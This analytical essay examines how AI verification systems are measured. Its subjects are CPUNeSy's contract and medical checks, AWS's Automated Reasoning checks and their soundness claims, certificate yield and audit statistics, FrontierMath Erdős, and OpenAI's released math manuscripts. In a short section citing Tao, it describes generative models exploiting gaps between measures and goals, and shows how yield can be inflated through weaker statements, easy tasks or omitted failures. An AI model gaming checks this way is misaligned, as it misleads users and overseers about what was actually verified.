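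Legal questions show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Adding more voters would not solve this. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, in a standard statistical model of correlated errors, majority voting keeps a positive error rate however many models vote. If each voter is right 95% of the time and the hidden scores that determine their errors have a correlation of ½, the majority's error rate approaches 1% as voters are added. If the voters were independent, it would approach zero.

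### Rechecking the facts in real contracts

Readings that agree can share the same mistake, so CPUNeSy adds a check against the source when it handles real contracts. The test uses *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021), a dataset built from 607 non-disclosure agreements. For each agreement, a system must decide whether each of 17 fixed statements, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination", is entailed, contradicted or not mentioned.

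*CPUNeSy* compared two versions that used the same facts from both runs. One required only that the runs agree. The other also required a language model to reread the contract and confirm each fact that contributed to the answer. Any difference between the versions is therefore due to the rechecking.

| Model and policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
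| DeepSeek, agreement only | 1,533 | 252 | 306 | 85.4% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek, with rechecking | 1,482 | 189 | 420 | 79.9% | 11.3% |
| Seed, agreement only | 858 | 128 | 51 | 95.1% | 13.0% |
| Seed, with rechecking | 844 | 120 | 73 | 93.0% | 12.4% |

For DeepSeek, rechecking withheld 63 of the 252 wrong answers (25%) that had passed the agreement check, along with 51 right ones, and coverage fell by 5.5 points. For Seed, it withheld 8 of 128 wrong answers (6%) and 14 right ones. The two models seem to have worked on different contracts, since the question totals, 2,091 and 1,037, match 17 statements about each of Koreeda and Manning's 123 test contracts and 61 development contracts, respectively. Some of the difference between the models may therefore come from the contracts.

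Whether rechecking is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention. With DeepSeek, rechecking led to 63 fewer wrong answers and 114 more abstentions, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer is more than 1.81 times as bad as an abstention. With Seed, the threshold is 2.75. These figures don't account for the extra computation.

Most of the wrong answers got through, probably in part because the model that rereads the contract can share the bias of the model that wrote the facts. Certified answers were also not noticeably better than the others. CPUNeSy gives no certificate for "not mentioned", because a missing derivation might only mean that the model overlooked a fact. Without these answers, DeepSeek has 991 certified ones, of which 119 (12.0%) were wrong, compared with 70 (10.3%) of its 680 uncertified answers. For Seed, the rates were 12.8% and 12.0%. The two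 groups contain different kinds of question, so certification did not cause the difference, but a user could not have treated the certificate as a sign of a safer answer.

Some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, found that many ContractNLI labels reflect a lawyer's reading rather than strict logic. For example, one contract allows the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Strictly, this rules out purposes not stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. When they re-annotated 400 examples by strict logic, they changed 109 labels, 71 of them from entailed to neutral, although their totals for the new labels add up to 500 rather than 400.

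A translator can match the lawyer's reading by adding the unstated assumption as a fact, but a strict source checker should reject that fact because the contract does not contain it. This may explain some of the 51 right answers that rechecking withheld for DeepSeek. But a checker that freely accepted unstated assumptions could also accept obligations with no basis in the contract, which Wang and colleagues saw models add.

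### Medical calculations and the uncertified fallback

MedCalc-Bench Verified has 1,100 questions that require a medical calculation from a patient's note. CPUNeSy has the model extract the values twice, checks their types and units, and runs one of 55 calculators if the two extractions agree. In the open-book baseline, the model receives the formula and does the calculation itself. When CPUNeSy abstains, it can return the same model's open-book answer, which has no certificate.

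| Full-pool accuracy | Open-book baseline | CPUNeSy, no fallback | CPUNeSy with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 76.2% | 72.5% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek | 85.5% | 63.5% | 90.4% |

With the fallback, the system beats the baseline by 13.9 points for Seed and 4.9 for DeepSeek. *CPUNeSy* attributes these gains to the uncertified fallback rather than the certified channel, which alone scores below the baseline because it abstains so often.

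The fallback keeps abstentions from counting as errors, but CPUNeSy's advantage over the open-book baseline comes from running the calculators. The fallback gives the same kind of answer as the baseline, so if it reuses the baseline's recorded answers, the two systems score equally on every question where CPUNeSy abstains. Any gain must then come from the questions CPUNeSy answers itself. For Seed, the calculators got 797 of these 858 questions right, while the baseline's total implies that it got about 644 right.

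Sixty-one of Seed's 858 calculated answers were still wrong. All 55 calculators reproduce the reference answers when given the reference inputs, so the errors must come from the extracted values. For example, if a model twice picked an old blood test instead of the latest one, the number would have the right type and unit, and the runs would agree.

The calculators could match the reference answers and still be medically wrong if the same bug affected both. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of the benchmark, found such a bug in a calculator that scores a patient's other illnesses. A misspelled variable name gave every patient with liver disease zero points for it, and the error carried over into the reference answers.

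The fallback also mixes less reliable answers with the calculated ones. For Seed, 93% of the calculated answers were right, compared with 80% of the fallback answers (194 of 242). For DeepSeek, the figures were 95% and 81%. According to the paper, applications should therefore show users which answers passed the checks and which came from the fallback.

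## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks: policy compliance with a stated soundness figure

CPUNeSy is a research system, but companies can already buy a similar check for their chatbots. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has sold Automated Reasoning checks since August 2025 as part of Bedrock, its service for running AI models. A company uploads a policy, such as an airline's refund terms, and the service checks whether each chatbot answer follows from it. An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, describe the system in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. They call it ARc and report that its soundness exceeds 99%.

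### From a policy to rules

The first stage happens once for each policy. A language model goes through the document passage by passage and writes down variables and rules. Each variable has a type (true or false, a number, or one value from a fixed list) and an English description. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this rule as an example:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
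```

It means that full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months are eligible for parental leave.

People can then review the rules in this notation or in English sentences that a program builds from fixed templates. They can write test questions with expected verdicts, or have a solver generate scenarios and mark the ones that should be impossible. A "fidelity report" links each rule to the sentences behind it and scores how accurately the rules represent the document. The review is optional and is hard work for long documents; one 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

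### From an answer to a verdict

The second stage happens for every answer. Language models translate the question and answer into premises P, which are the facts of the case, and a claim C. A solver then compares them with the policy's rules, M:

| Verdict | Meaning | Evidence returned |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | P contradicts M | the conflicting rules |
| Invalid | M and P imply that C is false | the rules that C violates |
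| Valid | M and P imply C | the rules that prove C |
| Satisfiable | M and P leave C open | one scenario where C is true and one where it is false |
| Translation ambiguous | the models disagree about P or C | two competing translations |
| No translations | the policy has no variables for the text | the untranslated text |
| Too complex | the input exceeds the limits | none |

ARc tests for "impossible" before "valid". Otherwise contradictory premises would make every claim "valid", as in a vacuous Lean theorem.

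Three language models translate each answer separately, and the solver measures how far the translations agree. The confidence in a pair (P, C) is the share of translations that imply "if P, then C" without ruling out P. By default, all three must support a pair, or the verdict is "translation ambiguous". The translations need not be identical, and one that leaves out a premise but reaches the same conclusion can still count as support.

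For a "valid" verdict, the user receives the translation and the relevant rules, which are enough for someone else to rederive the verdict with a different prover. Unlike an LRAT file, they don't include a proof, so the other prover has to find one.

The scenarios can be useful even when the verdict is only "satisfiable". In one of An and colleagues' examples, a pensioner with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot replies that this is not enough. The ordinary senior price is $35.75 with tax, but visitors can buy credits at a discount, which lowers it to $35.34. ARc returned one scenario without credits and one with them. Two older Claude models judged the same answer valid.

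### One refund question

An and colleagues also tried ARc on Ryanair's refund policy. Before anyone reviewed them, the rules included these two:

1. If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, no refund is due.
2. If the passenger was denied boarding, a refund is due.

A passenger writes that her flight operated but she did not travel because she was denied boarding. The chatbot tells her that she is eligible for a refund. ARc translates the exchange as follows:

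- **Premises:** `didFlightOperate` is true, `didPassengerTravel` is false, and `flightDisruptionReason` is `DENIED_BOARDING`.
- **Claim:** `isRefundEligible` is true.

Rule 1 implies that no refund is due, and rule 2 implies that one is. The premises therefore contradict the policy, and ARc returns "impossible" with both rules as evidence. The chatbot was right, but the automatic translation had failed to connect the general rule with its exceptions, which the policy lists in a later section.

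Suppose a reviewer adds "unless the passenger was denied boarding" to rule 1. The solver then tests the claim again by assuming that no refund is due. This contradicts rule 2, so the claim follows and the verdict is "valid".

Now suppose a second passenger arrives after the gate has closed, and staff do not let him board. The chatbot again promises a refund. If the airline uses "denied boarding" only for passengers who arrive on time, the correct reason is `OTHER`, and the verdict depends on how the models read this one variable:

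| Reading of `flightDisruptionReason` | What the policy implies | Verdict on the promised refund |
|---|---|---|
| `OTHER` | no refund, by rule 1 | Invalid |
| `DENIED_BOARDING` | a refund, by rule 2 | Valid |
| no value | neither | Satisfiable |

If one model reads `OTHER` and two read `DENIED_BOARDING`, the default threshold blocks the answer. If all three make the mistake, ARc approves the false promise with full confidence and cites rule 2. Redundant translation, like CPUNeSy's second run, catches errors that only some of the translations contain, but not a misreading they all share.

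AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* warns of a similar error, in which "2 years" of service becomes `tenureMonths = 2` instead of 24. It recommends stating the unit and the conversion in the variable's description.

### Ten false approvals in 1,689 decisions

The main test uses ConditionalQA, a dataset of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. An and colleagues took 391 questions with labelled answers and created wrong answers by removing conditions, reversing conclusions or merging contradictory answers. This gave 377 valid examples and 186 that were not valid. They ran each example three times, giving 1,689 decisions. Nobody corrected the automatically generated rules.

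They define soundness as

1 − (false approvals / all decisions),

where only "valid" counts as an approval. At the default threshold, ARc approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrongly, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. The same results give three other measures:

- The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that ARc approved, was 10/558, or 1.8%.
- Precision, the share of approvals that were right, was 169/179, or 94.4%.
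- Recall, the share of right answers that ARc approved, was 169/1,131, or 14.9%.

| Method | Soundness | False positive rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 1.8% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 99.2% | 2.5% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| ARc, single translation | 98.4% | 4.8% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| LINC | 99.9% | 0.2% | 98.7% | 6.6% |
| Three model judges, unanimous | 98.2% | 5.4% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
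| One model judge, extended thinking | 97.1% | 8.8% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 21.1% | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| FACTS Grounding, whole response | 83.8% | 49.1% | 78.3% | 87.6% |

LINC also translates text into logic, but it could not produce a usable translation in 696 of the 1,689 cases. The last four methods use language models without a solver.

Requiring unanimous agreement instead of using a single translation reduced ARc's false approvals from 27 to 10 but almost halved its recall. ARc had a third as many false approvals as the three judges, largely because it approved fewer than half as many answers. The difference in precision, 94.4% against 92.4%, could easily be due to chance. Because each question ran three times, ARc's ten false approvals may come from as few as four questions.

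The wrong answers also came from mechanical edits, and An and colleagues acknowledge that real chatbots may make different mistakes.

### Measured soundness and logical soundness

ARc's soundness is a rate measured on a test set, so it can be 99.4% despite ten false approvals, whereas a single false acceptance would make the gcd checker unsound. ARc's solver may still be logically sound. If it is, and the test labels are right, all ten errors came from the policy rules or the translations.

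The rate also counts answers that ARc did not approve. Since it approved only 179 of 1,689, its soundness would have been 89.4% even if every approval had been wrong. A program that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues recognise that their measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall.

The paper's first version, which has the same title, was less clear about soundness. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) defined it in words as the probability that content classified as valid is actually valid. That is the definition of precision, which was 92.6% in their test, while their formula for soundness gave 99.2%. In the same test, requiring unanimous translations raised soundness from 98.6% to 99.2%, but only because ARc approved half as many answers. The share of approvals that were wrong rose from 6.2% to 7.4%. They also claimed that existing approaches could not reach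 soundness above 99%. The later version omits this claim and reports 99.9% for LINC.

Soundness depends on how many wrong answers the test contains, too. The table below keeps ARc's recall and false positive rate fixed and changes only the mix of answers:

| Share of answers that are wrong | ARc's soundness | ARc's precision | Soundness of approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 95% |
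| 33% (as in the test) | 99.4% | 94.4% | 67% |
| 60% | 98.9% | 84.8% | 40% |

A company therefore cannot apply either 99.4% or 94.4% to its own chatbot without knowing how often the chatbot is wrong.

### "Up to 99% verification accuracy"

AWS's public claims are broader than the paper's. The preview announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), promised "verifiable proof" that a response is accurate, from tools that "are not guessing or predicting accuracy". The launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), added the "up to 99%" figure and the phrase "provable assurance". Another notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS was still using the 99% figure in June 2026, in *Amazon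 Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

AWS doesn't explain in any of these announcements how it calculated the figure. In the paper's test, ARc's accuracy in the usual sense (the share of all decisions that were right) was 42.4%, and it detected 14.9% of the correct responses. Only its soundness was above 99%. The launch came before the paper, so the figure may come from a different test, and "up to" could refer to the best of several results.

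VentureBeat reports that AWS claimed at the preview to catch nearly 100% of hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). The paper gives more support to this claim, as ARc withheld approval from 548 of 558 wrong answers (98.2%). But it also withheld approval from 85% of the right answers, and it may have rejected some of the 548 because their translation was ambiguous, without proving an error.

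"Provable assurance" fits the solver's part, because the verdict is right if the rules and the translation are right. In its documentation, AWS describes the validation step as mathematically sound but warns that the translation step "may contain errors". The agreement threshold is only a way of predicting whether a translation is accurate.

### Few approvals by design

An and colleagues chose soundness over precision after feedback from customers who run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any given request is to receive a false approval. With 10,000 requests like those in the test, ARc would approve about 1,000 right answers and 59 wrong ones, and would leave the other 8,940 without approval. For the operator, 59 false approvals in 10,000 requests is a low rate, but the relevant figure for someone reading an approved answer is 59 in 1,060, or about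 one in 18.

The case for accepting so few approvals is that wrongly approving an answer, such as one telling a customer that they qualify for a loan at 0% interest, does more harm than a delay. A chatbot can revise an unapproved answer or pass the customer to a person. This approach is reasonable if the company has enough staff and the customer can wait. Each check already takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

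Revision can recover some of the lost answers. On policies from six companies, three rounds of revision using ARc's feedback raised the share of "valid" answers from 9% to 46%. But ARc also checked the revised answers, and each new attempt gives an error another chance to pass. If an answer stayed wrong through all three revisions and each check had an independent 1.8% chance of approving it, there would be a 7% chance that at least one of the four checks approved it.

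On ConditionalQA, ten rounds of revision raised the number of answers ARc approved from 55 to 123. The three unanimous model judges would have rejected about 43% of those 123. ARc's approval is therefore weak evidence that revision fixed the answers, although the 43% is not an error rate, because the judges also reject most correct answers.

### What "valid" leaves out

A policy model can be wrong. In the Ryanair study, ARc approved 13 answers using the unreviewed rules, and two of those approvals were false. After reviewers spent several hours revising the rules, it approved 20, all correctly, and recall rose from 25% to 45.5%. But the test had only 18 wrong answers, so the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 15%. The reviewers had also used some of the test questions while revising the rules.

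AWS has since automated part of this work. The service can now work out what to change so that a policy passes its tests, according to *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). Once a policy has been changed this way, passing those tests is no longer independent evidence that it is right, so the company needs new tests.

An answer can also contain something that no variable covers. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether it is genuine, the verdict might be "valid". The service will probably list the fake note as an untranslated premise, but it only reports findings and does not block answers, so the application has to look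 for that premise.

The chatbot's answer can also supply its own premises. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives "You qualify for parental leave since you've worked here for 18 months" as an example of a valid answer under a policy that requires one year. The claim that the employee qualifies would follow from the premise even if the chatbot had invented the 18 months.

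*The Secret to Achieving 99% Accuracy in Generative AI* (YOU, 2025), a walk-through by an engineer at a Japanese technology company, includes a similar case. The only information about the patient in the test question is that he needs caution with medication. The answer adds that he has "specific characteristics from guidance" and is therefore at high risk, and the service returns "valid". CPUNeSy's gate would require the source text to support such a fact.

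Users may therefore read too much into the word "valid". The reference page for programmers makes this more likely because AWS first says the verdict means that the claims "are true", and only then adds that they follow from the policy and the premises. YOU's title goes further, presenting AWS's figure for verification as a figure for generative AI itself.

### No independent measurement

Nobody outside Amazon appears to have published a measured evaluation of the service in 2025 or 2026. YOU's walk-through reports no error rates. *VERAFI* (2025), a financial question-answering system, puts the generated rules into the model's prompt instead of using them to check finished answers, so its results do not test the checker. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, repeats the paper's soundness figure without rerunning the test. He objects that people still have to handle the cases automatic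 verification cannot settle, and that programmers who use AI tend to accept whatever they are shown.

Byron Cook, who leads AWS's work on automated reasoning, told VentureBeat that some customers had let AWS review their data. He said the tool performed about as well as people with the rule book in front of them, but the article gives no figures. Outsiders cannot repeat the paper's test because its extended version of ConditionalQA is not public. They could still test the service on their own policies, using real chatbot answers that people have labelled.

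## How to report certificate yield

In ARc's 99.4% soundness figure, every answer that ARc did not approve counts as a success. Someone deciding whether to use such a system needs to know how often it delivers an approved answer and how often an approved answer is right.

If a system attempts N tasks and the checker accepts certificates for A of them, the certificate yield is A/N. A task counts as attempted once the system has received it, so N includes tasks that end in an abstention, a rejected certificate, a crash or a timeout.

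"Certificate yield" is not a standardised term. Researchers publish related figures as coverage, recall, accuracy or just a score, and these can differ widely for the same system. For example, CPUNeSy with DeepSeek had 79.9% coverage on contracts, but only 991 of the 2,091 questions ended with a certificate, a yield of 47%.

Semantic precision is the share of accepted certificates whose answer is also right for the question as intended. The checker cannot calculate it, because the intended question is not part of its input. People have to estimate it by comparing a random sample of accepted certificates with their sources.

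Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all tasks that end with a right answer and a certificate:

(accepted / attempted) × (accepted and right / accepted) = accepted and right / attempted.

If ARc's approvals count as certificates, its yield was 10.6% and its precision 94.4%, so 10.0% of its decisions were approvals of right answers.

### A worked audit

Suppose a system attempts 1,000 tasks and the checker accepts 720 certificates. Auditors draw 100 of the 720 at random and find that 91 are right for the intended question. The yield is 72% and the estimated precision is 91%. Their product, about 66%, estimates the share of attempted tasks that produced an accepted certificate that is right for the intended question.

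Another sample of 100 might have contained 88 right answers, or 94. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true precision. With p as the share of right answers in a sample of n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 91 out of 100, this gives a range of about 84% to 95%. Multiplying both ends by the yield gives 60% to 69% for the product. The system probably issued about 65 wrong certificates, but it could have issued as few as 35 or as many as 117.

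The yield is a complete count for these 1,000 tasks, so it needs no uncertainty interval when it describes only them. If the tasks are a random sample of what users will ask, the yield for future tasks could be anywhere from 69% to 75%.

Now suppose a rival system has a yield of 90%, but only 65 of its 100 audited certificates are right:

| System | Yield | Precision | Right and certified | Wrong certificates |
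|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 72% | 91% | 65.5% | about 65 |
| Rival | 90% | 65% | 58.5% | about 315 |

The audits are large enough to show that the rival's certificates are less reliable, but not that the first system delivers more correct answers. The rival's product could be anywhere from 50% to 66%, which overlaps with the first system's range. Auditing 400 certificates from each system would probably show whether it does.

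The product should not replace the other two figures, because a system with a yield of 65.5% and no wrong certificates has the same product as the first system, which certifies some wrong answers.

### Who audits, and how

The auditors should not know which system produced a certificate or what result its developers hope for. They will tend to expect right answers if they know that everything in the sample has passed a checker. Mixing in some deliberately faulty translations reduces this bias and shows what share of faults the auditors miss. If they miss one in six, as the two-stage review in *Beyond Compilation* did, the nine faults they found suggest a true total of about 11, and precision falls to 89%.

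First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, gives an idea of the work involved. In its second round, according to Adamczewski and Bloom, two or three referees from a pool of thirty experts reviewed each of 39 written proofs double-blind. Most developers will spend far less effort on each certificate, but auditing certificates is also easier, since the checker has already verified the proof and the auditors only have to judge what it proves.

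An average can also hide a group of tasks with much worse certificates, such as the incorrect steps in LeanSide. If a system handles several kinds of task, the auditors should sample enough certificates from each kind to report each kind separately.

### When the audit finds nothing

A system can pass an audit without a fault and still have issued wrong certificates. If a share q of the certificates is wrong, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no wrong ones is (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% for q = 1%. So if an audit of 300 certificates finds no faults, an error rate of about 1% is still just compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a system that issued 10,000 certificates could have issued about 100 wrong ones.

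If the audits find no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of audits. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would therefore require about 3,000 audits with no faults found. The limit is higher if auditors miss faults. If they miss one in six, the limit after 300 clean audits is 1.2% instead of 1%.

### How to reach 90% without a better system

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao applies Goodhart's law to research: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He thinks AI makes this worse for two reasons. Generative models optimise for output that looks satisfactory, so they are unusually good at finding where a measure differs from what it is supposed to measure. The AI industry also has a financial incentive to produce achievements it can quote.

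Certificate yield is an easy target. Suppose the developers of the first system want to raise its yield from 72% to 90%. They can do this in at least three ways, none of which makes the system any better at the original tasks:

| Change | Accepted / reported tasks | Precision | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 / 1,000 | 91% | 66% |
| Prove weaker statements for 180 failed tasks | 900 / 1,000 | 73% | 66% |
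| Add 1,800 easy tasks | 2,520 / 2,800 | 97% | 88% |
| Leave out 200 failed tasks | 720 / 800 | 91% | 82% |

Weaker statements are the easiest of these to detect. The system replaces a question it cannot answer with one it can, and the checker accepts the proof. Auditors measuring semantic precision can detect this if they compare each statement with the original question. The product does not change, because none of the 180 extra certificates correctly answers the intended question.

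A weaker answer can still be useful if the user knows it is weaker. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, proposes certificates for the data that language models pass to other software. If the system can certify only some of the claims in an answer, it keeps the part with the greatest total weight, drops the other claims and records what it dropped. Koomullil labels this outcome "Residue", separate from "Certified", "Partial" and "Abstain". A developer who counted every verdict except "Abstain" as a certificate would report a higher yield for the same output than one who counted only "Certified".

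Easy tasks are harder to detect, because they also raise precision and the product. An auditor would find nothing wrong with the 1,800 extra certificates. Readers can detect the change if the developers publish the list of tasks before the run and report a separate yield for each kind of task.

Yield can depend heavily on the mix of tasks. One of Koomullil's certificates concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to represent the meaning of a text. It is useful only if edits that alter the meaning change these numbers more than rewordings do. In his tests, this condition held for 20–30% of short queries designed to be difficult, but for 98–100% of long paragraphs. A test with nine paragraphs for every short query would therefore give a yield of at least 90%. Koomullil reports the two kinds of text separately and recommends the certificate only for long ones.

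Leaving failures out of a report does not change precision, so an audit of the accepted certificates cannot reveal the omission. Readers can detect it from the total number of tasks attempted, which should equal the sum of accepted certificates, rejections, abstentions, crashes and timeouts.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Tao's main complaint about the evidence for AI in mathematics is that people announce successes but not failures. They also often leave out how many attempts the system made, how much computation and human help it used, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator".

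Their own benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, published in September 2026, fixes the denominator in advance. It consists of 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that Bloom selected from 652 open problems on his website. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. The model has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and the proof counts if Comparator accepts it.

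Adamczewski and Bloom reported results for all five models they ran. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

These percentages are certificate yields. Every model gets the same statements, so people can also review what the statements mean before the run instead of auditing the certificates afterwards. For example, Bloom's review of the machine-translated statements applies to every proof any model submits. Reviewing in advance works for a benchmark but not for a system that translates a new question from each user.

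The difference between 3% and 0% is statistically small. If the 68 conjectures were a random sample of similar problems, a model that solved none of them could still have a true success rate of about 4%. But when Adamczewski and Bloom ran Astra again on the same conjectures, it resolved one of the two in all six attempts and the other in all four, so those two results were not luck.

### What a proof costs

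Adamczewski and Bloom's paper also shows how easily a test can exceed a fixed budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and removed one disproof that had cost $405. Without this correction, the score would have been three out of 68, or 4%.

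The paper acknowledges that the correction is imperfect. Astra was shown the wrong remaining budget, so it may have worked at a different pace than it would have with the correct figure. The paper also puts the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, based on 68 attempts at $300 each, but its own account of the overspending implies a cost of about $37,000.

The extra attempts had larger budgets and different settings. Counting these, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom report this result separately, since the other models did not get the same chances. The cost of a success depends heavily on which attempts one counts:

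| Attempts counted | Conjectures resolved | Cost per conjecture resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two successful ones in the benchmark run | 2 | $218 and $247 |
| The whole benchmark run, with the $300 limit | 2 | about $10,000 |
| All attempts, including the extra ones | 5 | over $44,000 |

The figures in the first row are correct, but someone who wants a new theorem also has to pay for the failed attempts. The last row shows how quickly the price can rise when a developer keeps trying the unsolved problems. Astra made between two and five complete attempts at 56 of the 63 unresolved conjectures, and all 172 attempts failed.

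By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, uses its web page to separate solutions from official runs, solutions from its own extra attempts and solutions from elsewhere. Combining them would give a solve rate of 25%, but nobody knows how many attempts the outside solutions took.

Solutions that are now public may also enter the training data of later models. Adamczewski and Bloom's remedy is to remove conjectures that someone solved before a model's training data ends, and to compare all the models on the rest. This makes the denominator smaller, but unlike leaving out failures after a run, it does not depend on which conjectures the new model fails to solve.

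### Penalties for wrong answers

Competitions for verification software, which checks other programs, subtract points for wrong answers. In 2024, the annual competition SV-COMP awarded 2 points for correctly reporting that a program met its specification and subtracted 32 if that report was wrong. Correctly reporting a violation earned 1 point, and wrongly reporting one lost 16. An answer of "unknown" scored zero. In most categories, a correct answer earned points only if a separate validator confirmed its witness.

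In 2024, VNN-COMP, the competition for programs such as Marabou that verify neural networks, gave 10 points for a correct result and subtracted 150 for an incorrect one.

These numbers determine when an entrant should abstain. In SV-COMP, claiming that a program is correct scores 2p − 32(1 − p) points on average, where p is the probability that the claim is right. This is positive only if p is above 94%. The threshold is the same for reporting a violation, and almost the same in VNN-COMP.

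Under the VNN-COMP rule, both hypothetical systems would do worse than one that always abstained. The first would earn about 6,550 points for its right certificates and lose about 9,750 for the wrong ones, leaving −3,200. The rival would score −41,400 despite its 90% yield.

The right penalty for a score of this kind depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, so 15 times the reward will be too severe for some uses and too mild for others. The competitions start from formal problems, so they penalize wrong verdicts but not mistranslated questions. A developer could apply the same penalty to faults that an audit finds.

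### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Commercial announcements rarely give enough information for this kind of calculation. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results, all of which a model had also formalised in Lean. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison, in his link blog (2026), noted that the company had not reported how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. He also read the $2,000 as the cost per problem, but OpenAI's wording describes a total.

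If the figure is a total, the average is $200 per result, close to the $218 and $247 that Astra's successful attempts cost in FrontierMath Erdős. Those attempts included writing the Lean proofs, while OpenAI's model wrote its Lean proofs afterwards. Whether or not it is a total, the figure covers only successes.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. This time it also reported how many problems it had posed to the model, roughly 4,000 according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so the number of manuscripts is not the number of problems solved.

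About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports from the repository. If each family has one main result and answers one problem, the shares are:

| What one counts | Number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts | 722 | 18% |
| Families | 372 | 9% |
| Families with a formalised main result | about 156 | 4% |

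Only the last row resembles a certificate yield, and it is a rough estimate. A family may answer several problems. The problems missing from the collection may also include unpublished successes as well as failures, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

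Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. OpenAI says there are thousands. A list would be much more useful than a total because it would let mathematicians see in which fields the model often fails and judge whether the 4,000 problems included many easy ones.

OpenAI also published the average computation per result, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. But according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, it did not release the prompts or the computation for each problem, although its own advisory group had recommended disclosing prompts and costs. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes part of a prompt that told the model to resolve the problem even if it was open. Such an instruction may discourage a model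 from abstaining, so the prompt matters for interpreting the yield.

### Corrections after publication

A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the same construction. The company also revised fourteen others to repair proofs, correct claims or clarify assumptions, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

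According to Mowshowitz, all three withdrawn manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs. This is only weak evidence that the Lean proofs were working, because the three manuscripts are related and effectively count as one error, and most main results had no Lean proof anyway. Comparing the number of later corrections in the two groups would be more informative.

OpenAI says an internal audit found the error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts. If it was an internal audit, the number of manuscripts it covered would help readers judge the rest, because one error in 20 manuscripts would be much more worrying than one in 700.

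The withdrawn manuscripts should stay in the record as failures. OpenAI keeps earlier versions public, so anyone can calculate how much of the original collection remains.

Nobody has published a blind audit of a random sample. The closest is Kevin Buzzard's informal review of thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant to him and that only one was formally verified. A manuscript can be relevant without being correct, and thirty manuscripts from one field do not represent the whole collection.

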